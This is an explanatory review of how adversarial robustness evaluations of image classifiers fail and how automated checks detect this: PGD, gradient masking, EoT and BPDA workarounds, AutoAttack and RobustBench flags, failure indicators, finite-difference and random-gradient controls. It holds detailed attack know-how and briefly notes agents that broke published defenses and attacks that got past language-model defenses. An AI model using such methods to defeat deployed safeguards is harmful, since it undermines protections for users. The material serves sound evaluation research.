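# Automated checks on adversarial robustness evaluations: failure indicators and tests with planted adversarial examples

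## Why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and noted that the model often gives the wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defenses, which are changes to a model, its training or the handling of its inputs that are meant to make such alterations harmless.

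Researchers usually judge a defense by attacking it and counting how often the attack fails. But an attack can also fail because it contains a bug, stops too early or follows useless information, and then the defense looks stronger than it is. This has happened often enough that some researchers now build automated checks on the evaluation. The problems these checks look for depend on what an evaluation measures and how the standard attack works.

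### What robust accuracy measures

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one it is unclear what would refute the claim. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Most of the evaluations discussed here are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and how the defense works, but not the random numbers the defense will draw at test time.

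In most of this work, a single number, the perturbation budget ε, defines what the attacker can do. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example for x if the distance between the two is at most ε and the model misclassifies x′. The distance is usually a norm, such as the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this norm, a budget of 8/255, common for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, lets every pixel value change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

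Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial examples within the budget for 350 of those. The remaining 600 images give a measured robust accuracy of 60%. Anyone can verify the 350 successes by running the altered images through the model. The 600 failures show only that this attack, with these settings, found no adversarial examples. If a better attack succeeds on 250 of those images, measured robust accuracy drops to 35%, even though the model hasn't changed. The measured 60% is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, which could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

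*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the true adversarial risk as the average loss (a number for how wrong the model's output is) at the worst point within ε of each input. An evaluation measures the average loss at the points its attack returns, which can't be higher than the loss at the worst points. The measured risk is therefore biased downwards, unlike ordinary test error, which is an unbiased estimate. The paper calls the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and it can be large. PixelDefend, a defense that cleans up images with a generative model before classifying them, had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation and less than 10% under the paper's.

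Computing the worst case exactly would show whether a network is robust, but this is usually intractable for networks of realistic size. Random testing is not an adequate substitute because it can miss rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker searches for failures deliberately, so a good evaluation has to include such a search.

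### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made central to both attack and defense. PGD adjusts the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the network's loss.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, write the attacker's problem as follows:

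minimize L(x + δ, yₜ; θ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here x is the original input, a list of d values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, δ is the perturbation, yₜ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and θ stands for the model's weights. A low loss L means that the model gives the answer yₜ. For an untargeted attack one puts the true label y in place of yₜ and flips the sign of L, so that the search drives the model away from the correct answer. Their generalized algorithm, which covers PGD and most of its relatives, runs like this:

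1. Choose a starting point. It can be the original image, a randomly perturbed copy, or even an image from the target class.
2. If the model is not differentiable, or its loss is too rough to follow, choose a surrogate model θ̂ that is smoother. Otherwise use the model itself.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel the direction and rate at which the loss changes, and take a step of size α against it: δ ← δ − α∇ₓL(x + δ, yₜ; θ̂).
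4. Project δ back into the permitted set, so that it respects both the budget and the range of valid pixel values.
5. Repeat the gradient step and the projection n times, then return the best perturbation from the whole run, meaning the one that fools the model with the lowest loss.

The ℓ∞ version of PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with a step size of 2, each step moves a pixel by exactly 2. Four upward steps take a pixel from 120 to 128. If the budget is 8, a fifth would take it to 130, and the projection puts it back to 128. A pixel that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, the maximum pixel value. On a bumpy loss surface, the search can pass through an adversarial example and then move away from it, and code that returns only the last point then records a failure.

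Some evidence suggests that PGD works well on ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. However, they did not rule out isolated points with higher loss. Their experiments also covered only normally trained networks and networks trained on adversarial examples, so the evidence does not extend to defenses that reshape the loss surface.

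### Two readings of the same failure

When PGD finds no adversarial examples, either there are none or the search was too weak, and the robust accuracy alone doesn't show which. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a defense that trains a group of networks to disagree with one another, and whose reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4%. The original evaluation had run PGD for only 10 steps. Changing the attack's settings removed most of the apparent robustness. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three repeats of the attack on each image to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image far from the original and works its way back towards it, reduced the accuracy to 0%.

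An attack can also fail because of its code. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved, a score they call optimality. APGD, a widely used variant of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The researchers trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Someone who used the second library would have reported the model as more robust than it was, with no obvious reason to doubt the result.

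An attack can also run as written and still fail against a model that isn't robust. This is called gradient masking. The model's gradients are useless to an attacker, but adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe several causes. Some defenses include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values, so small changes to the input have no effect until the rounded value jumps. Others use random numbers, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the gradient in the next. Still others chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

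A model's gradients can vanish without anyone intending it. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study of attacks on ballot-reading models, found that some networks had gradients of exactly zero after ordinary training, because their predictions were so confident that the remaining differences were lost to floating-point rounding.

### The two standard remedies

For randomness the remedy is to average. If a defense computes f_r(x), where r stands for its random draw, the attacker wants the gradient of the expected output and can estimate it from n draws:

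∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation (EoT) to attack a defense that resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. The strongest attack its designers tried had left 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. EoT reduced the accuracy to 0%.

When a defense includes a step without a usable derivative, an attacker can approximate the gradient using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defense first applies a preprocessor g, such as JPEG compression, and then a classifier f. The attacker runs the real g in the forward pass, so the model's output is the true one, but computes the gradient as if g were a smooth function with similar outputs. Since such a preprocessor leaves the image nearly unchanged, the simplest substitute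 is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

The strength of a BPDA attack depends on how closely its stand-in approximates the defense. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the identity works reasonably well for blurring filters and JPEG, but poorly for purifiers built on diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise), because these alter even clean images considerably. A failed BPDA attack on such a purifier is therefore weak evidence that the purifier is robust. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that re-evaluations with EoT and the full gradients found that earlier work had overestimated these defenses, and put their robust accuracy at about 46%.

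Fixing the attack can sometimes show whether a defense is robust or the original attack was just weak. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. The accuracy of one of them, Hyperprior, collapsed once the attacks worked around its masked gradients. Another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy. PGD with the true gradients was the strongest or nearly the strongest attack on it, as expected if those gradients were informative. However, an attack with a substitute gradient sometimes did better at a large budget, so some masking may remain.

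### Why attacking harder was not enough

An attacker can use averaging and stand-ins in an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of a particular defense and targets all its parts. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the two defenses that did not rely on masked gradients was adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples generated by PGD. Its accuracy under attack stayed at 47%.

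By 2020 nearly all designers attacked their own defenses adaptively, but this didn't help much. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from recent conferences, almost all of which had been evaluated with adaptive attacks, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Many designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defense, and others had adapted the wrong part of the attack. For example, one detector flagged an image as adversarial if the model's class scores shifted unusually when noise was added. Its designers attacked it with PGD combined with EoT, but PGD pushes the model towards extreme confidence, which was enough for the detector to flag the images. Tramèr's group instead modified each image so that its class scores approached those of an ordinary image from another class. They applied EoT to that objective and brought the detection rate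 to zero.

They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That is now too strong a claim, because Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, used language models from early 2025 to build agents that broke 13% of a set of real published defenses, or 21% with a stronger model. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still called robustness to small perturbations largely unsolved and many evaluations lacking in rigor. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past twelve defenses for language models, most of which had an attack success rate (ASR, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal) near zero in their original evaluations.

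All these corrections came from experts who built a better attack by hand, one defense at a time. A 2019 checklist covered what researchers should look out for, but applying it took much of the same expertise. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to show that a robustness evaluation is unsound without first breaking the defense. Their paper, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compares this to mathematics, where a referee can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without having to disprove the theorem.

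### Passive checks and active tests

A passive check inspects an attack's results or its run without changing the defense. Pintor and colleagues propose six such checks, called indicators of attack failure, each computed to detect one known way an attack can fail. As in software testing, if no indicator fires, the known faults are absent, but a stronger attack may still exist.

An active test modifies the defense so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then runs the original attack on the modified version. If the attack misses this known example, its failure on the real defense is weak evidence that the defense is robust, though the defense may still be robust. The binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues works this way, and they compare it to a programmer's unit test.

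Either kind of check can miss a flawed evaluation, which leaves an inflated robustness figure uncorrected, or raise a false alarm about a sound one, which sends people looking for a better attack that may not exist. Zimmermann and colleagues call a flawed evaluation that passes their test a "false positive", but it is a false negative, or a miss, if the test is viewed as a detector of flawed evaluations. Their paper also uses "false positive rate" in the ordinary sense, for defenses that reject harmless inputs.

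## Checks that compare one attack result with another

The simplest passive checks need only the results of two attacks on the same model. If attack A can do everything that attack B can, A should succeed at least as often. If B succeeds on an image where A fails, A has missed an adversarial example. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes several such relations as sanity tests for an evaluation's results. A violation is good evidence that something is wrong with the stronger attack. Passing these tests is much weaker evidence that the evaluation is sound, because two bad attacks can easily pass them.

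### Relations within one attack

An iterative attack such as PGD should beat a single-step attack, which takes one large step along the gradient. The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it probably contains a bug, or its steps are so large that it keeps overshooting. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. The loss should mostly fall, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help. However, an iterative attack can pass this check and still perform poorly. A weak form of adversarial training can distort the gradients around each image so that a single step is ineffective. Almost any iterative attack will then beat the single-step one, even if it stops far too early.

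Success should also rise with the perturbation budget ε, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. If success falls as the budget grows, the attack is flawed. If it levels off early, the attack may be unable to reach the larger perturbations. For example, an attack that takes ten steps of 1/255 can't change a pixel by more than 10/255, so raising the budget from 10/255 to 16/255 doesn't expand its search.

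At a very large budget, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray square, and no classifier can tell identical images apart. With no budget limit, an attack should succeed on every image, since it could swap in a picture from another class. An attack that fails even then is faulty, and Pintor and colleagues later made this test one of their six indicators.

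Random noise is a very poor attack, but it usually satisfies the relations about the budget. Its success tends to grow with ε, and once ε covers the whole range of pixel values, the noise can overwrite the picture completely. An evaluation that used only random noise could therefore produce a plausible curve of accuracy against budget and still greatly overestimate the defense's robustness at 8/255.

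Doubling the number of steps should not change an attack's success rate if the attack has already converged. If the rate rises, the original attack stopped too soon. For CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although some cases have needed a million. This check would probably have shown that the ten-step evaluation of the ensemble defense described earlier used too few steps. But it can't detect an attack that makes no progress. If the gradient is exactly zero, the image stays at its starting point however many steps the attack takes, so the measured accuracy is stable whether or not the model is robust.

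### Relations between different kinds of attack

A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, and more, so white-box attacks should do better. The checklist compares PGD, a white-box attack, with three kinds of attack that don't use the defended model's gradients. Gradient-free attacks query the model and use only its outputs. Transfer attacks build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the defended one. Random-noise attacks try randomly sampled perturbations. If any of these beats PGD, the most likely explanation is gradient masking, at least for image classifiers. For language models, white-box attacks are less reliably the stronger ones.

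Uesato and colleagues made the early case for using gradient-free attacks as a check. Their attack, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), estimates the gradient by trial. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, measures the loss L a small distance c to either side of the current image x, and computes

g = v · [L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)] / 2c

The attack averages g over many draws, then, like PGD, takes a step and projects the result back into the budget. The step is in the direction opposite to the averaged g. SPSA needs only the model's outputs, so it works on defenses that have no usable derivative. It also measures changes over a finite distance, which may be more informative than the exact gradient if the loss surface is very bumpy.

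One defense that Uesato and colleagues tested compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Adversarial examples transferred from the undefended model reduced the defense's accuracy on ImageNet to 15%, and SPSA reduced it to 0%. SPSA also broke PixelDefend. PGD was the stronger attack on an adversarially trained network, as expected, leaving it with 47% accuracy compared with 51% under SPSA. Uesato and colleagues took this as evidence, "far from conclusive", that PGD is close to the best attack on differentiable image classifiers.

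Transfer attacks are a less reliable check because their success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible, such as the same network without the defense. Even then, the transfer attack can be far too weak. Uesato and colleagues examined a defense that cleans images with a neural network before classification. Examples transferred from the undefended classifier left 75% accuracy, while PGD on the whole system left 0%. A faulty white-box attack that left 60% would have passed this check by beating the transfer attack, but the evaluation would have overstated the defense's accuracy by 60 percentage points.

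Random noise is an even easier baseline to beat. The checklist recommends trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. If any of them fools the model on an image where PGD failed, PGD needs fixing. But adversarial examples can be far too rare for random sampling to find, so a broken attack may still outperform noise, or neither may succeed at all.

The argument that white-box attacks should win also applies only to the best attack that someone with full knowledge could run, and PGD is just one option. The Square Attack is a gradient-free method that repeatedly picks a random square in the image and shifts the pixels inside it by up to the full budget. According to *Square Attack* (2019), the attack beat the white-box attacks on all nine models in one set of tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On one well-known adversarially trained MNIST model, it lowered the measured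 robust accuracy to 92.58%, a new record. The gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples, but the model still resisted every known attack on most images. A violation is therefore a reason to improve the attack, but it gives little indication of how far the accuracy will then fall.

The opposite error, in which the relation holds but the evaluation is wrong, can happen when a defense blocks both kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that randomizing a model was the most common way to make gradient-free attacks fail. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) gives an example. Adding a small trainable network in front of an ordinary classifier produced models with strongly masked gradients, even though every component was differentiable. Square and a gradient-free version of PGD were partly effective against single models of this type. Simple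 randomized ensembles of these models defeated those attacks as well as gradient-based ones, and by the paper's estimate scored close to the state of the art on AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks.

### Why averages can hide a violation

Carlini and colleagues recommend making these comparisons separately for each image. Average success rates can be in the right order even though the weaker attack breaks images that the stronger one missed. Suppose an evaluator runs PGD and a gradient-free attack on ten images that the model classifies correctly:

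| Images | PGD | Gradient-free attack | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 4–6 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 7–8 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 9–10 | fails | fails | fails |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 50% | 20% |

PGD does better on average, so the relation holds. But PGD missed adversarial examples for images 7 and 8, which the evaluator should investigate. An evaluator should also count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. In the table, this gives a robust accuracy of 20%, whereas using only the single best attack gives 40%. Carlini and colleagues add that in practice the two figures are often very close.

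In Uesato and colleagues' comparison, SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This is stronger evidence against masking than the averages of 47% and 51%, which could also occur if the two attacks broke largely different images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used the same check on a new defense. Its strongest model had 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, and a plot of the final losses for each image showed few cases where SPSA did better. The check took a lot of computation, since SPSA needed more than 300,000 model evaluations per image with 40 steps and a batch of 8,192.

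Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defenses would pass every item, while some of the strongest defenses, including PGD-based adversarial training, don't satisfy them all. They say evaluators should consider each item, including the advice to try any new attack on a deliberately broken model, in the context of the particular defense rather than follow the list mechanically. According to Pintor and colleagues, most researchers neglected the guidelines, which is one argument for building the checks into the software that runs the attacks.

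### AutoAttack's warnings and the RobustBench flag

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so users don't have to tune anything. Two are versions of APGD, a gradient-based attack that adjusts its own step size, and they use different losses. The third, FAB, also uses gradients and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth is Square. In its first large test, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

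In September 2021 its developers added automatic checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable. Most of these inspect the model:

- **Randomness:** the model gives different outputs for the same input.
- **Zero gradients:** the gradient with respect to the input vanishes, so the gradient-based attacks have nothing to follow.
- **Optimization at test time:** the model runs its own optimization loop before answering, which makes gradients very expensive or unreliable.
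- **Output range:** the model appears to return probabilities, while the attacks expect the raw scores that come before them.
- **Number of classes:** the model has too few classes for the targeted attacks as configured.

The remaining check comes from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It flags an evaluation as potentially unreliable if the Square attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones, so every image Square breaks is one that all the gradient attacks failed to break. The flag requires more than 20 such images on the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set, but only one in a quick test on 100 images.

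The flag came from a single case. A network with an unusually bumpy loss surface had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Square alone accounted for more than ten points of the drop, which suggested that the gradient attacks were not working well. Croce and colleagues then ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. This confirmed the warning and showed that AutoAttack's figure had been at least 11 points too high. The network was the only flagged entry when they published the benchmark.

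Pintor and colleagues object that a black-box attack takes a lot of computation and may also fail, so the flag can miss flawed evaluations. Standard AutoAttack allows Square 5,000 queries per image, against 100 steps for each run of APGD, and Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. *RobustBlack* (2024) also lists considerable variation in performance between architectures and datasets as one of Square's shortcomings. Pintor and colleagues argue that their indicators find the same problems without the extra computation, by inspecting the gradient attack's run. They seem right about the misses. But when Square succeeds, it produces an adversarial example that anyone can verify, whereas an indicator shows only a symptom of a problem.

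This comparison isn't available for randomized defenses. AutoAttack's version for such models runs two forms of APGD with EoT and leaves out Square, so a user who follows the randomness warning and switches to it loses the check for masked gradients. RobustBench avoids this problem by excluding randomized models, along with models that have zero gradients or optimization loops, because no standard evaluation works reliably on them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack also counts a success after evaluating a candidate only once, although a randomized model may give a different output next time. They evaluate candidates 20 times and keep the one that gives the lowest accuracy, which raised attack success by up to ten percentage points on diffusion-based purifiers.

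### What recent defense papers check

Many papers now include a short section on gradient masking, but some of the checks are more useful than others. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) propose a form of adversarial training that reuses adversarial examples from earlier rounds of training. To check for masking, they lengthened the attack on one of their models. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered the model's robust accuracy from 52.23% to 52.10%, and raising the number of random starts from one to 20 lowered it from 52.23% to 51.82%. They conclude that the attack is nearly as strong as it can be and that gradient obfuscation isn't a problem.

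These numbers show that this version of PGD has converged, but not that it is close to the best attack. They also don't rule out masking, because an attack on a model with vanished gradients would produce equally flat results. In the paper's main comparison, the new method's model kept 52.97% accuracy under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, but 49.79% under AutoAttack. All the other adversarially trained models in the comparison also had lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The choice of attack can also change how the models rank. MART, an older method, had higher accuracy than TRADES under PGD (52.71% to 51.72%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (47.22% to 48.84%).

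The AutoAttack result is therefore the more useful evidence for MemLoss, partly because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, Square. The number of images that only Square could break would be the most informative figure for detecting masking, but a single AutoAttack score doesn't show it.

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) provides a weaker example. It defends a malware classifier by rounding the input features more coarsely when the classifier is uncertain. To rule out gradient masking, it lists three checks: the gradients don't vary too much, they can pass through the rounding step using an approximation, and the defense holds up against two adaptive attacks. But all the attacks in the evaluation, including these two, use gradients, and there is no gradient-free, transfer or random-noise attack to compare them with.

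Misleading gradients can make several attacks fail for the same reason and so produce similar results. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi argue that similar results across several attacks suggest genuine robustness, but they attribute their especially good result against one of these attacks to "gradient disruption" caused by the rounding, which is a reason to suspect masking. A gradient-free attack that can query the complete system, including the rounding, would be a much better test.

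## Checks on gradients and the loss surface

Comparing attacks requires running at least two, and it exposes a fault only if the supposedly weaker one succeeds where the other failed. Examining the gradient that the attack will follow is often less work. If the gradient is zero, or has little to do with how the loss changes, the attack will probably fail whether or not the model is robust.

### Missing and unstable gradients

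Pintor and colleagues compute two of their six indicators before the attack starts. Indicator I1, "unavailable gradients", is 1 if the gradient of the loss at the original input x has zero norm or if the software returns an error while computing it, and 0 otherwise. The usual fix is BPDA, which substitutes a usable derivative for the component that lacks one.

Indicator I2, "unstable predictions", is for models that have a gradient but whose loss jumps around so much that following it is pointless. It draws s random points from a small ball of radius r around x, and compares the loss Lᵢ at each point with the loss L₀ at x:

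V(x) = min( (1/s) Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, 1 )

I2(x) is 1 if V(x) reaches a threshold. Pintor and colleagues use 100 points, a radius of 0.001 and a threshold of 10%. For example, suppose there are only four points, and the loss is 2.0 at the image and 2.1, 1.7, 2.6 and 1.9 at its neighbors. The relative changes are 5%, 15%, 30% and 5%, so V is about 14% and I2 is 1. The fix is EoT, which averages the loss over the model's random draws or over random perturbations of the input.

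The radius of 0.001 is very small. Moving a CIFAR-10 image that far changes a typical one of its 3,072 values by about 0.00002, or roughly one two-hundredth of a step on the 0–255 scale. A smooth loss would hardly change over that distance, so a 10% variation is strong evidence of noise. But I2 can miss wider bumps that would still trap an attack that moves each pixel by 1/255 or 2/255 at a time. Dividing by L₀ also makes trivial changes look large when the loss is close to zero, and V is undefined when L₀ is exactly zero.

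To save computation, Pintor and colleagues calculate both indicators on only ten random images and report a fault if any image shows it. This rule is sensible for faults that affect most images, but it can miss rarer ones.

### Zero gradients in ballot readers

*Busting the Paper Ballot* found a loss of exactly zero in ordinary models with no defense. These models classify 40 × 50-pixel images of ballot bubbles as marked or unmarked. Their last step, the softmax, turns two raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

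For one image of a mark, the logits were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit floating-point numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸. The computed probability was zero, so the model's output was exactly [1, 0].

The gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Here that is [1, 0] − [1, 0] = [0, 0]. Backpropagation multiplies this by the derivatives of the earlier layers, so the gradient is also zero for every pixel. A similar-looking image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave "blank" a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient was not zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign here, so a tiny gradient is enough as long as it isn't zero.

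The symptom also appeared in the attack results, where success did not always rise with the budget. One network's robust accuracy was 0% at a budget of 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255, which lets the attacker set every pixel to any value.

The researchers repaired the attack by changing its loss. They adapted the difference-of-logits-ratio loss from AutoAttack, which works on the logits directly and so avoids the softmax. The original version divides by a gap that involves the third-highest logit. A two-class model has no third logit, so they kept only the numerator:

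L = −(z_y − z_other)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and the attack tries to raise L. The derivatives of L with respect to the two logits are −1 and +1, no matter how confident the model is. A random starting point would have been a less reliable fix, because the gradient can also vanish after the first step.

The results for one architecture, ResNet-20, show how loosely the number of zero gradients relates to the error in the robustness figure. The researchers trained it once on clearly filled or blank bubbles only, and once on a dataset that also included ambiguous marks. They counted zero gradients on 1,000 images of clear bubbles, half of them marked, and attacked each model with both losses:

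| Training data | Zero gradient at the first step | Robust accuracy at 8/255, old loss → new loss | Robust accuracy at 255/255, old loss → new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% |
| With ambiguous marks | 179 of 1,000 | 30.4% → 0% | 64.4% → 0% |

I1 would have flagged every image for the model trained on clear bubbles. The attack was broken, but the repaired attack also found no adversarial examples at 8/255. The other model had far fewer zero gradients at the start, yet the repaired attack lowered its measured accuracy at 8/255 from 30.4% to zero. I1 checks gradients only at the starting image, so it can't detect ones that vanish later in the run.

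A random sample of ten from those 1,000 images would include at least one with a zero gradient about 86% of the time, so the one-in-ten rule would usually flag the second model. But only 23 of its 500 marked bubbles had zero gradients. An evaluator who tested ten marked bubbles would miss the fault about 62% of the time.

### Comparing the gradient with a measured slope

A gradient can also be nonzero and wrong. One way to check is to move the input a small distance η in both directions along a line, measure the change in the loss, and compare the resulting slope with the slope that the gradient predicts. For a direction v of length 1, the two numbers are:

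v · ∇L(x)  and  [L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η

They should nearly agree if the gradient is correct and the loss is smooth at that scale.

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) applied this finite-difference check to their own defense, which passes images through a randomized set of small trained filters before an ordinary classifier. They train the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions, which means an attacker who averages over the filters gets little useful gradient information. This kind of defense particularly needs a check for masking because it is designed to make gradients less useful.

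They tested ten random directions per image on an ImageNet classifier. The median gradient norm was 1.67, and the median mismatch between the two slopes was 0.005 to 0.008, depending on η. They concluded that the gradients were informative and not masked.

The mismatch is small in absolute terms, but it is at least as large as the typical slope being checked. An ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and in a space that large a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The slope along it is typically only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. If the software had returned a gradient of all zeros, the mismatch would have been about 0.004 and the defense would still have passed. Testing along the gradient's own direction would be much more informative. The slope there should be about 1.67, so a mismatch of 0.005 would be good evidence that the gradient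 is correct.

Their plot of the loss surface has a similar problem. The surface looks smooth and almost flat, but the plot covers only a square that extends 3/255 along each of two random directions. Because the directions have length 1, even the corners of the square are only about 0.017 from the image. A perturbation that changes every value by the full budget of 4/255 has a length of about 6, more than 350 times that distance. The surface could look flat in this plot and still be very rough over the region the attack has to search.

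Even a well-designed finite-difference check only establishes that the gradient is correct at one point. On a bumpy loss surface, that gradient may describe only the nearest bump. *Keep It Real* measured roughness directly, as the standard deviation of the loss over a patch of the surface. It was 0.054 for an undefended classifier. With a compression defense added, it was 0.334 when the defense produced less realistic images and 0.316 when they were more realistic. The researchers concluded that the defense masks gradients to some extent in both settings, but that something else must make the realistic setting more robust. That seems reasonable, although a single standard deviation can't show whether the bumps are the kind that stop an attack.

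### Replacing the gradient with random noise

Another way to test whether an attack benefits from the gradient is to run the attack without it. *Keep It Real* did this for Hyperprior, the compression defense mentioned earlier. It ran PGD for 400 steps on 5,000 ImageNet images, then repeated the attack with a random vector in place of the gradient through the defense.

Accuracy without an attack was 79.20%. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 79.18% with the real gradient and 78.74% with the random one. At 16/255, the figures were 77.84% and 76.58%. The real gradient was evidently useless, since the attack did slightly better with the random one. An attack that took its gradients from a trained imitation of Hyperprior then reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 0.02%.

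This control has an advantage over the finite-difference check because it tests whether the gradient helps over a whole attack, not whether it is correct at one point. It is also easy to interpret when the budget is large. At 16/255, 400 steps of ordinary PGD reduced every other defense in the comparison to less than 2% accuracy, so Hyperprior's 77.84% already looked suspicious.

Equal results are harder to interpret at a small budget. If a model has no adversarial examples within the budget, attacks using real and random gradients will both fail, as they presumably would at 8/255 on the ballot reader trained on clear bubbles. The control can also miss partial masking, because a real gradient may carry enough information to beat random noise even when a better attack would do far more damage.

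### Measuring how much an attack could still gain

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) uses the gradient to judge whether an attack has finished its work. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced it to monitor the attacks that generate training examples. Suppose the attack started at x⁰ and has reached xᵏ. FOSC estimates how much the loss f could still rise if the attack moved to the best point within the budget, assuming that the gradient at xᵏ holds everywhere:

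c(xᵏ) = max ⟨x − xᵏ, ∇f(xᵏ)⟩ over all x with ‖x − x⁰‖∞ ≤ ε

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The maximum has a simple form:

c(xᵏ) = ε‖∇f(xᵏ)‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x⁰, ∇f(xᵏ)⟩

The term with the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute values) is the largest gain the budget allows. The inner product is the part of that gain the current perturbation has achieved. A value of zero means that, based on the gradient, no further gain is possible within the budget.

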